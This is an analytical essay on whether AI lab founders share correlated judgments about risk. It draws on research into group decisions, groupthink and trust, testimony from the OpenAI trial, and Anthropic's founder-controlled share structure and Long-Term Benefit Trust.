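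The groups were nevertheless quite confident that they had chosen well. When most members started with the same preference, the group kept to it in 29 of 35 cases. Half of the groups used a formal procedure, either listing pros and cons or assigning each member a candidate to speak for. These groups felt that they had weighed the arguments better, but three of them found the best candidate, compared with five of the groups without a procedure.

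Groups need to share what their members know to decide well, but sharing it is often not enough. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much the group discussed information that just one member had. But in an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, people read the transcript of a discussion in which all the information was mentioned, and most of those whose own information had been misleading still missed the right answer. They had judged each new fact by whether it fitted the choice they already preferred.

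The other members of a founding team may never hear what a lone outsider knows, and if they do, they may explain it away. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, every group that overcame a hidden profile had at least two members who favored the best candidate from the start. Only seven groups did so, but the result suggests that adding a second outsider could help more than averaging the members' judgments would predict.

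The effect of years of working together on this problem is less clear. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of strangers and groups of acquaintances identify the suspect in a criminal case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, while groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member had clues that nobody else had. This was because the groups with acquaintances pooled their information, whereas strangers merely added up their opinions. However, Coffeng and colleagues cite other research in which groups whose members knew each other shared less information. If Gruenfeld and colleagues are right, founders who know each other well have an advantage in pooling what they know, as long as they know different things.

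These experiments probably overstate how often real teams go wrong. The researchers arranged the facts so that most people would start out mistaken, and nobody knows how often that happens at an AI lab. The students and board members also worked from memory under time pressure, while a lab's leaders can reread a test report and question the person who wrote it. On the other hand, executives deciding whether to release a model have no experimenter to assure them that a right answer exists.

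### Founders from the same employer

Entrepreneurs often start companies with former colleagues, which is partly good for the new company. *The influence of founding team company affiliations on firm behavior* (Beckman, 2006) compared founding teams whose members had worked at the same company with teams whose members came from different ones. According to a summary by UC Santa Barbara, where Beckman teaches, the study covered 141 high-technology firms with 329 founders, who had worked for about 1,300 previous employers.

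Founding teams whose members had worked for the same employer tended toward what management researchers call exploitation, which means improving on familiar methods. They had a shared understanding of the work and brought products to market faster. Teams whose members came from many employers tended toward exploration, the search for new ideas and opportunities. Only firms whose founders had some past employers in common and some different ones were more likely to grow.

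Firms were also almost 40% more likely to change their basic concept when someone from a different company joined the founding team. Newcomers may spot flaws in the original plan, or founders may bring in outsiders once they have started to doubt it.

Anthropic has both kinds of tie. All seven founders came from OpenAI, but their earlier jobs varied. Jack Clark was a technology journalist, Daniela Amodei worked at the payments company Stripe, and Jared Kaplan was a physics professor. Beckman counted all of the founders' earlier employers, so on this measure Anthropic's team is more varied than its shared history at OpenAI suggests. OpenAI's remaining founders also came from different jobs. Sam Altman had been running the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Greg Brockman had been Stripe's chief technology officer.

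Beckman did not study judgment about risk. Moving quickly on a shared understanding should help the founders when they have met a similar danger before, but could lead them to the wrong answer when the danger is new.

A founding team's initial mix of experience can also be hard to change. Beckman and Diane Burton later studied 170 high-technology companies and reported in *Bringing organizational demography back in* that some struggled to broaden the experience of their top teams even when they needed to. Early choices about jobs and people affected whom a company could recruit and keep years afterwards. Frontier labs have more money and prestige than most start-ups, so they should attract experienced executives more easily, but the founders still decide whom to include in their own discussions.

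### What varied executive teams achieve

Having a more varied executive team has only a small average effect on a company's performance, which suggests that shared backgrounds are not very harmful. Trevis Certo and colleagues combined earlier studies of executive teams in 2006 and found only modest links between a team's makeup and its company's financial results. A 1996 study of strategic agreement, similarity among executives and performance was subtitled "a report of resounding non-findings."

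A small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Varied teams may bring in more information but take longer to agree, and which matters more may depend on the company. Beckman and Burton see considerable evidence that varied teams do better in turbulent conditions, as Hambrick and Mason had predicted. But as with the research on tenure, most of these studies measured business success, and success may itself help a company hire more widely. Only a quarter of the 60 studies in one review that Beckman and Burton cite followed teams over time.

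The small effects may also reflect the limits of the usual measures, such as age and years in the company, more than the value of different opinions. Beckman and Burton describe two hypothetical companies whose executives have identical ages and lengths of service. In one, the executives run functions such as finance and marketing and have to cooperate. In the other, most of them run regions and compete for money. The two teams would look the same in a study that recorded only age and length of service.

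Demographic variety is an even weaker guide to how people judge AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both pioneers of deep learning who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, and LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group. Yet Hinton has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has called such fears preposterous. A man and a woman from different continents, thirty years apart in age, might reach the same conclusions after reading the same papers on AI safety.

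A lab could measure variety in judgment far more directly by asking its leaders to forecast outcomes it can later check, such as whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within a month. Each leader would write down a probability before the group discussed the question. After a hundred or so questions, the lab could compare the leaders' errors and estimate r. No lab has published such a record. It would help least with the rarest and worst outcomes, because the lab would have no results to score those forecasts against.

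### The labs' founders and their circles

Anthropic's founders previously worked at OpenAI, where four of them, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, co-wrote the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". It showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and size. Later results have largely confirmed this finding. But people who share such a starting point can also draw the same wrong conclusion about something else, for instance that dangerous abilities will appear as smoothly and predictably as overall performance improves.

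The social ties are close too. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about AI risk, announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela and lived in the same house as Dario. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. People with such close ties hear the same arguments at work and at home, and when a founder hears an idea from three friends, all three may have got it from the same source.

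None of this shows which way the founders would err. A team that came together partly out of concern about AI safety could overrate the dangers it has worried about longest and miss others. It could also trust its own good intentions too much.

The best evidence that people's views of AI vary with where they work comes from researchers, not founders. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked for non-profits or elsewhere in industry. The interviews were about AI that could do AI research and so help build its successors.

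Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the lab researchers mostly thought steady improvement would clearly lead there, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Academics were also more skeptical that automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Participants generally said their colleagues held views similar to their own.

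Each side works in a setting that encourages its view. All the lab researchers said they regularly discussed such scenarios at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, after decades in which AI fell short of what was promised. One said a researcher who raised these ideas risked looking like a crackpot.

Academics can therefore make correlated errors too. Replacing a lab's founders with seven professors who share the same skepticism would not increase its number of independent judges. Mixing the two groups would help. If r were 0.6 within each group and 0 between them, seven founders and seven professors would count as 3.04 independent judges, compared with 1.59 for fourteen founders. In practice, the two groups read much of the same research, so the gain would be smaller.

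The interviews are suggestive at best. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and did not choose the sample at random. One author, working alone, developed the categories for the analysis, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study found a difference in opinion but did not test who was right, so it could not measure whether participants' errors were correlated.

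### Whether insiders agree because they know more

Lab researchers can reasonably reply that they agree because they have seen better evidence. One former lab researcher attributed the gap between insiders' and outsiders' views largely to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone." People inside the labs had heard confident arguments about what AI would never do, and had then watched it do those things. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading labs' research, which suggests that lab researchers understood better than outsiders where the technology was heading.

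Better evidence makes insiders more accurate but doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose it halves each founder's error variance while r stays at 0.6. The seven founders together would then be as accurate as about three independent outsiders, which is a strong reason to listen to them. Adding one such outsider, with the best weights, would still raise that to about four. The outsider's opinion should then get a quarter of the total weight instead of 40%.

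When seven people draw the same conclusion from the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent confirmations, because if the report is wrong, all seven are likely to be wrong. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes this situation, in which experts' opinions depend on each other because the experts share information. A lab's leaders can be right to trust their evidence more than an outsider's and still be too confident because everyone around them agrees.

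Some of the agreement may be due to who chooses to work at the labs. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI often leave universities to join the labs, so some of them probably held their views before they saw any evidence from inside. More skeptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

The views of people who have left the labs are a rough test of these explanations, because these people have seen much of the same evidence but no longer work among the same colleagues. The four in the study had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was, which counts slightly against the idea that anyone who saw the evidence would agree. But four is a very small sample, and some of them may have left because they already disagreed, or may not have seen the latest results.

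A better test would be to show outsiders the labs' evidence and see whether they change their minds. If skeptical academics came to agree with the founders after a month with unreleased models and internal test results, it would seem much more likely that the founders agree with each other because of what they know. Such tests may become harder to arrange. Seventeen of the 25 people in the study expected labs or governments to keep more of their most capable coding and research systems for internal use, where most academics will never see them.

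## Cohesion, trust and open disagreement

Founders may also agree because those who have doubts keep quiet. The team can then make the same decision it would have made if nobody had noticed the danger. Closeness might make this more likely, because people dislike letting down their friends, or less likely, because old friends can be blunt with each other. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both ideas, and the evidence that closeness silences people is much weaker than one would expect from how well known the idea is.

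### Janis's model of groupthink

Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s. He compared American foreign-policy disasters, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion, with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought a close group facing a frightening decision relieves its stress by seeking agreement, and so stops weighing its options realistically.

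*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes the model as a chain in which certain conditions lead members to seek agreement, this produces eight symptoms, and the symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides.

| Link in the chain | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions: cohesion | Moderate to high attachment among members |
| Conditions: structural faults | Isolation from outsiders; a leader who pushes a preferred answer; no methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
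| Conditions: stress | An outside threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low confidence after recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma |
| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; explaining away warnings; stereotyped views of opponents; self-censorship; an illusion that everyone agrees; pressure on dissenters; members who shield the group from bad news |
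| Defects | Considering too few options; considering too few objectives; not re-examining the preferred option; not re-examining rejected options; searching poorly for information; interpreting it selectively; making no contingency plans |

Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. On his account, a close team should avoid groupthink if it has an impartial leader and a good procedure, and a team of strangers should not suffer from it even if they decide badly for other reasons.

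Suppose a lab's chief executive opens a meeting by saying a new model looks ready for release. One founder is uneasy about a test result, but sees six old friends nodding and says nothing. Two of the six are also uneasy and stay quiet for the same reason. Everyone leaves believing the decision was unanimous, and nobody has planned how to withdraw the model if the test result turns out to matter.

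### Ten historical decisions

Janis drew the theory from cases he had picked himself, so those cases could not also be a fair test of it. *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992), the most rigorous reanalysis, covered seven decisions that Janis had analyzed and three that he had suggested as candidates.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, describes their method. They used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group by how well each one fits. They did this from the point of view of each author who had written about the decision. They then compared the resulting profile with those of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal vigilant group, which searches for evidence and weighs its alternatives.

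The profiles matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. Among the three new cases, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted groupthink, but the American military operations to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980 did not. The advisers in both operations were fairly vigilant, yet both still went embarrassingly wrong.

Tetlock and colleagues then estimated how strong each link in the chain was. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted agreement-seeking, which strongly predicted the symptoms, which strongly predicted the defects. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to agreement-seeking, and the researchers suggested a simpler model that omitted both.

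Clark McCauley had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 after reexamining Janis's cases. In his analysis, the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted a preferred answer, and similarity among members. If he is right, a lab should worry more about its founders' shared training than about their friendship.

McCauley also distinguished public compliance from real agreement, which Janis had not separated. In the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers went along in public without being convinced, while in the other groupthink cases they came to believe in the plan. A secret ballot before the meeting would expose doubts that people are hiding, but not doubts they have already talked themselves out of.

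Ten cases are very few for estimating a causal chain, and all the evidence comes from people writing after the event. A historian who knows that an invasion failed will look for suppressed doubts, but may not look for them in a success. The test still counts fairly strongly against Janis's claim about cohesion, because this bias should have favored his theory.

### Laboratory tests of cohesion and leadership

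Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because the researcher decides which groups will be cohesive before anyone makes a decision. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies, which gave little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Three initially found that cohesion had no effect. In three others, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

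Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. But their data suggested that cohesion may harm decisions in large groups held together by personal liking rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group. Anthropic's founders probably have all three bonds, so this result doesn't show whether their closeness would help or harm their decisions.

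The leader's behavior had a much more consistent effect. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, groups whose leaders stated a preferred solution early discussed fewer options and tended to accept the leader's choice. But members of these groups privately agreed with their group's choice less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. In other experiments, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and censored themselves more.

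Procedures and accountability also seem to help, though the evidence is thinner. In one reanalysis, the groups that disagreed least and made the worst decisions were highly cohesive and had no adequate procedure. Marceline Kroon and colleagues made some groups accountable for their decisions. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and made fewer risky decisions than groups that were not accountable, although a follow-up found similar effects only among men.

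These experiments are a poor guide to people who have been through a great deal together. In 1978, John Courtright varied cohesion by telling some students that their group would be compatible and others that they probably wouldn't like each other, so nobody risked losing a long-standing friend by objecting. The findings about leaders are a better guide, because a chief executive who speaks first has at least as much influence over colleagues as a student leader has over classmates.

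Stress may also change the effect of cohesion. Marlene Turner and colleagues warned some groups that if they failed, a video of it would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under this threat decided badly, as Janis would have predicted. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat also decided badly, which his theory does not explain.

### Work teams and executives under pressure

Studies of real companies complicate the theory further, because some symptoms of groupthink also appear in teams that do well. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team chose a crisis from the past year, and its members separately rated how the team had behaved and how well it had resolved the crisis.

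Choi and Kim measured six of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink and found that they tended to occur in two sets. One set was pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away warnings. The other, which they called group identity, was belief in the team's morality, a sense of unanimity and a sense of invulnerability.

Of the two groups of symptoms, suppressing dissent went with more defects in a team's decision-making (a correlation of 0.44), while a strong group identity went with fewer defects (−0.41) and better reported results (0.47). The best predictor of reported results was how actively a team dealt with people outside it (0.56). Activity within the team was only weakly related to them (0.16). This fits Katz's finding that engineering groups suffer when they lose contact with outsiders.

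The result for group identity calls for caution because the three items measuring it had low internal consistency and members rated their own team's success. A team that believes it is invulnerable will probably also believe it handled its crisis well. Choi and Kim reduced this problem by comparing ratings from one half of each team with ratings from the other half, but both halves may have shared the team's flattering view of itself.

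In *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) applied the Q-sort method to the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each at one time when it was succeeding and one when it was failing. Janis's ideal types fitted moderately well, with failing teams resembling groupthink and successful ones resembling vigilance. But successful teams were also cohesive, took risks and had strong, opinionated leaders, all of which Janis associated with groupthink. Failing teams had plenty of internal debate, to the point of splitting into factions.

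A company's performance may affect how people describe its leaders. Writers tend to call a chief executive decisive when the company does well and domineering when it does badly, and the same arguments can look like healthy debate or infighting depending on the results. The study also counted a team as successful if it satisfied the groups its strategy depended on. An AI lab could satisfy its investors and customers for years while taking a risk that none of them understood.

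### The parts of the theory that survive

Reviewers disagree about how much of groupthink theory is worth keeping. Esser concluded that it still prompts useful research, and counted ten well-documented historical cases of groupthink. Aldag and Fuller compared it to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, another appealing theory that others applied to nearly everything, though Maslow had based it on a small, unusual sample. They also objected that case studies often lack a comparison. When Esser and a colleague counted signs of groupthink before the *Challenger* launch, they had no similar count for a good decision.

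Later evidence also counts against the groupthink model. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, recounts an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the model's predictions. Only two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Aldag adds that many people now use "groupthink" for whatever precedes a bad decision, which makes the theory true by definition and useless for prediction.

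The best-supported claims are that groups consider less when their leader pushes an answer and decide worse when they lack a sound procedure. The historical cases give some support to the claims about isolation and similarity. There is very little support for the claims that close teams are especially prone to groupthink or that all its symptoms occur together. Calling Anthropic's founders close-knit is therefore little reason to suspect groupthink. It would be more useful to know whether Dario Amodei gives an opinion before the others speak.

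### How trust keeps argument from turning personal

The case for close teams depends on the distinction researchers draw between "task conflict", which is disagreement about the work itself, such as whether a test was strong enough, and "relationship conflict", which is friction over personalities or values. The two usually occur together, so a leader who encourages task conflict may get relationship conflict as well.

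In *Task conflict and relationship conflict in top management teams*, Simons and Peterson (2000) tested why teams that disagree about their work also tend to have personal conflict. One explanation is that people mistake criticism of their work for a personal attack. If so, the two kinds of conflict should be less closely linked in teams whose members trust each other, because people who expect good faith are less likely to take offense. They found this pattern in 70 top management teams. They found only weak support for a second explanation, that people cause offense by arguing harshly.

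All 70 teams ran US hotel companies, according to a summary on Hospitality Net. Simons said trust lets people "speak their mind without offending one another." Hotel executives make few decisions that could cause catastrophic harm, but trust should have the same effect wherever one executive has to tell another that a favorite project is unsafe. If a safety lead wants to delay a model, the colleague who built it may suspect a grab for influence. The colleague is more likely to ask what the tests found if the two have dealt fairly with each other for years.

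Members of a team that has kept its arguments civil will probably trust each other more as a result, so the survey doesn't prove that trust came first. A team that argues without offense may still reach the wrong answer.

The largest body of evidence on that is a meta-analysis by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, first published in 2012. A version appears in de Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*. It combines 116 studies covering 8,880 groups, and adds a third kind of disagreement, "process conflict", about who should do what. These are the average correlations, corrected for measurement error:

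| Correlation with | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group performance | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Trust | −0.45 | −0.53 | −0.59 |
| Cohesion | 0.00 | −0.44 | −0.48 |
| Members' satisfaction | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.61 |

On average, then, groups that argue more about their work perform neither better nor worse, but the results vary a lot between studies. Task conflict was more harmful in studies where it was more closely correlated with relationship conflict. The meta-analysis estimates that if the correlation between the two kinds of conflict is 0.6 higher, the correlation between task conflict and performance is about 0.2 lower. If Simons and Peterson are right that trust weakens the link between the two kinds of conflict, it would help reduce this harm.

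Disagreement about the work, or task conflict, also seems to be better for top management teams than for lower-level teams. Its correlation with performance was 0.09 among top teams and −0.21 among lower-level teams. The first figure comes from 19 sets of results covering 2,464 groups, and its margin of error just includes zero, so it is safer to conclude only that task conflict does not generally hurt top teams.

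Some of that difference may come from how researchers measured performance. Studies of top teams often used the company's financial results, and the correlation between task conflict and performance was higher in studies that used financial results than in those that used overall ratings. In studies that measured decision quality, the outcome closest to a judgment about risk, the correlation was an estimated 0.44 higher than for overall performance, holding other features of the studies constant.

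The zero correlation between task conflict and cohesion is also an average of very different results. Teams that argued more were much closer in some settings and much less close in others, so a team can be close and still argue. But trust was lower in teams with more conflict of any kind, including task conflict, so even a good argument may reduce the goodwill the team needs for the next one. A founding team that has built up trust over six years can probably withstand more of these arguments than a team of recent arrivals.

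### When trusted colleagues stop checking

Trust can discourage people from checking each other's work, a drawback that these studies of conflict could easily miss. People see less need to check the work of a colleague whose competence they trust, and may feel that doing so would be insulting. Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004) and found that members who trusted each other were more reluctant to monitor one another. High-trust teams performed better when members had little individual autonomy, but worse when each member worked largely alone.

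Suppose a colleague's safety reports contain a serious mistake 5% of the time, and a careful check catches 80% of those mistakes. If somebody checks every report, 1% will still contain a mistake. If teammates trust the colleague enough to check only one report in four, 4% will. Such trust is often justified, but even a much better colleague, who makes a serious mistake only 2% of the time, would leave mistakes in 1.6% of reports with the lighter checking, which is more than the less reliable colleague would leave with full checking.

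Each founder usually runs a different part of the company, which is the arrangement in which Langfred's teams did worse. At Anthropic, for instance, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Daniela Amodei is president. The problem could also affect formal approvals, such as those that Anthropic's October 2024 policy left to two co-founders. A second signature adds protection only if the second signer would sometimes refuse, and someone who has trusted the first signer for a decade may read the file less closely than a stranger would.

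MBA students have much less at stake than the leaders of a lab, who might check each other carefully because the consequences are so serious. The kind of trust they have may also matter. Trusting a colleague's competence makes it tempting not to check their work, but leaders who trust each other's honesty can argue more easily and could still insist on reading the test results.

### What Anthropic's leaders say about trust

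Dario Amodei puts an unusual amount of effort into cohesion. In February 2026, he estimated that he spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his working time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. He works from a document of three or four pages, covers anything from product strategy to geopolitics, and takes questions. During the week, he also answers employees and posts his thoughts on an internal channel.

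Amodei said that the company tries to hire people it trusts, so that its chief executive can be "entirely unfiltered" with them, and that employees trust that their colleagues are there for the right reasons. He was describing a workforce of about 2,500 at the time, not specifically the seven founders. In a 2025 interview with John Collison of Stripe, Amodei recalled warnings that a company with seven founders on equal shares would fall apart. All seven are still there, which is better evidence of their attachment than his remarks in interviews.

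The shared mission and confidence in everyone's motives that Amodei describes are close to what Choi and Kim called group identity. In their study, group identity was associated with better decisions, as rated by the teams themselves. But a founder who believes that all the others mean well might be slow to suspect that one of them is rationalizing.

A leader speaking frankly to employees is also different from employees speaking frankly to the leader. A chief executive who explains problems frankly gives employees better information, which should help them spot mistakes. But in his fortnightly talk, Amodei also lets several thousand people know what he thinks. If he gives his view before a decision, Leana's results suggest that people will raise fewer alternatives. If he speaks afterward and employees ask hard questions, the talk could have the opposite effect.

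### Sworn accounts of mistrust at OpenAI

Former leaders of OpenAI have described something close to the opposite, some of them under oath in the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Sam Altman had sowed distrust among top executives. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person."

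Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who has since left, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In the memo, he blamed this behavior for a loss of trust and productivity, according to Fortune (2026). Helen Toner, a former director, spoke of a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to board oversight. Sutskever helped remove Altman in November 2023 but soon backed his return, which he testified was an attempt to save the company from destruction.

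In testimony about a safety decision, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she said no. According to an account on Techyes, she checked with another executive, Jason Kwon, whose version differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

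If Murati's account is right, the review went ahead because she checked Altman's statement. A colleague who trusted him completely might have accepted it without checking. But the episode is weak evidence that mistrust is a good safeguard, because the check depended on one executive having the time and standing to verify what the chief executive said. Executives who must do this routinely have less attention left for the model itself, and will sometimes fail to check a statement that matters.

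The witnesses had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Sutskever founded another, and Toner was on the board that removed Altman. Musk, who brought the case, owns a rival lab, and OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change of structure, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Murati and Sutskever described Altman fairly.

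These accounts also may not describe OpenAI's leaders in December 2026. All three witnesses have left, and the leaders who remain may trust each other more, partly because the people who distrusted Altman are gone. The comparison with Anthropic is also uneven, because OpenAI's former executives were answering hostile lawyers, while Amodei, who still runs Anthropic, was describing it to a podcaster.

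### Evidence of actual argument

Neither set of statements shows how vigorously a lab's leaders argue about risk. A close team may argue constantly or hardly ever. Leaders who distrust each other may also avoid open argument and complain to the board or to allies instead. Sutskever complained to OpenAI's directors in a 52-page memo, which suggests that he did not think he could settle the matter with Altman face to face.

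The most specific report of a disagreement at Anthropic is about publicity. At a meeting with investors and advisers in 2026, a director suggested a charm offensive stressing AI's benefits, such as new drugs. According to The Information, Amodei rejected the idea on the grounds that "the stakes here are more existential" than they had been for earlier technology companies. The same article describes him as largely ignoring advice from outside a "tight inner circle".

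That description resembles two of the best-supported conditions in groupthink research, isolation and a leader who pushes an answer. The incident is harder to interpret. The director did speak up, and Amodei refused because he thought AI's dangers were too serious to gloss over. A chief executive who ignores investors may be protecting safety from commercial pressure. It would be more worrying if Amodei dismissed an outsider's warning about a model just as quickly, but an argument over advertising is weak evidence either way.

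A better test would be a decision on which the founders had strong reasons to disagree. Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate, citing competition and a lack of regulation. If a founder argued against this and the others changed the policy in response, their trust was helping them disagree openly, as Simons and Peterson would hope. If all seven agreed within an hour, that could mean that the case was overwhelming or that nobody wanted to be the one to object, and the company's stated reasons are compatible with either explanation.

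## Founder control, patience and the power to remove leaders

At most public companies, shareholders who think the leaders are making serious mistakes can elect new directors, who can replace the chief executive. Founder control removes this option by giving founders voting rights that let them decide company matters regardless of how other shareholders vote. These founders can stay as long as they like, whether their years together have improved their judgment or made it worse.

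The case for founder control is that caution costs money immediately, while nobody can see the accidents it prevents. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If delaying a model had lost the company a tenth of that revenue, the delay would have cost $1.7 billion in a quarter when it was already making a loss. An angry investor could campaign for directors who would release the model, but if the founders hold most of the votes, the campaign cannot succeed and probably never starts. The founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from this kind of pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, but they would also protect founders who released a model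 too early.

### Anthropic's founder share

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it described five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
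| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers matters put to all shareholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Their financial stake is much smaller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, which comes to 10% for all seven. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how the founders' company votes.

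That company votes as a majority of its members choose, so any four of the seven founders control the Class F share (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders, so public investors effectively decide. If they split 60–40, so does the whole vote. A yes-or-no question always produces a majority when all seven founders vote, but a tie is possible if only six do.

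The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining at the company. Until then, control can become more concentrated as founders leave. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the rule requires a majority of the continuing founders. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could therefore direct 50.1% of the vote.

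Even after the share lapses, shareholders will not be able to change the board quickly. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups, each serving three-year terms, a common defense against hostile takeovers.

Anthropic amended the filing in early November to add its third-quarter results and new text about AI safety. The final prospectus kept the founders' 50.1% (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The arrangement is now in force. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). A photograph in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) shows all seven founders at the opening bell.

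### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders do not control its board. Three of the seven directors are elected by general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic set up the trust to keep the company to its legal purpose. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company noted when it announced a new trustee in July (Anthropic, 2026).

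Trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing directors. They also advise its leaders, but Anthropic told investors that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. The trust would probably have to do this through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the company's charter just before the share sale, found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Its pseudonymous author presumed that the notice was meant to give the trust's directors time to object.

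The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the current trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defense and technology.

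Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The trustees must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. The committee cannot veto their choices, so the founders have no formal power to choose who oversees them. But trustees who keep reappointing each other could become a long-standing team, with the habits that Katz found in engineers. This is not yet a problem, because Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October.

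The trust is less separate from the company than these rules suggest. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023. Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded. The empty seat belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want an executive job later has a reason not to antagonize the executives, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while a trustee.

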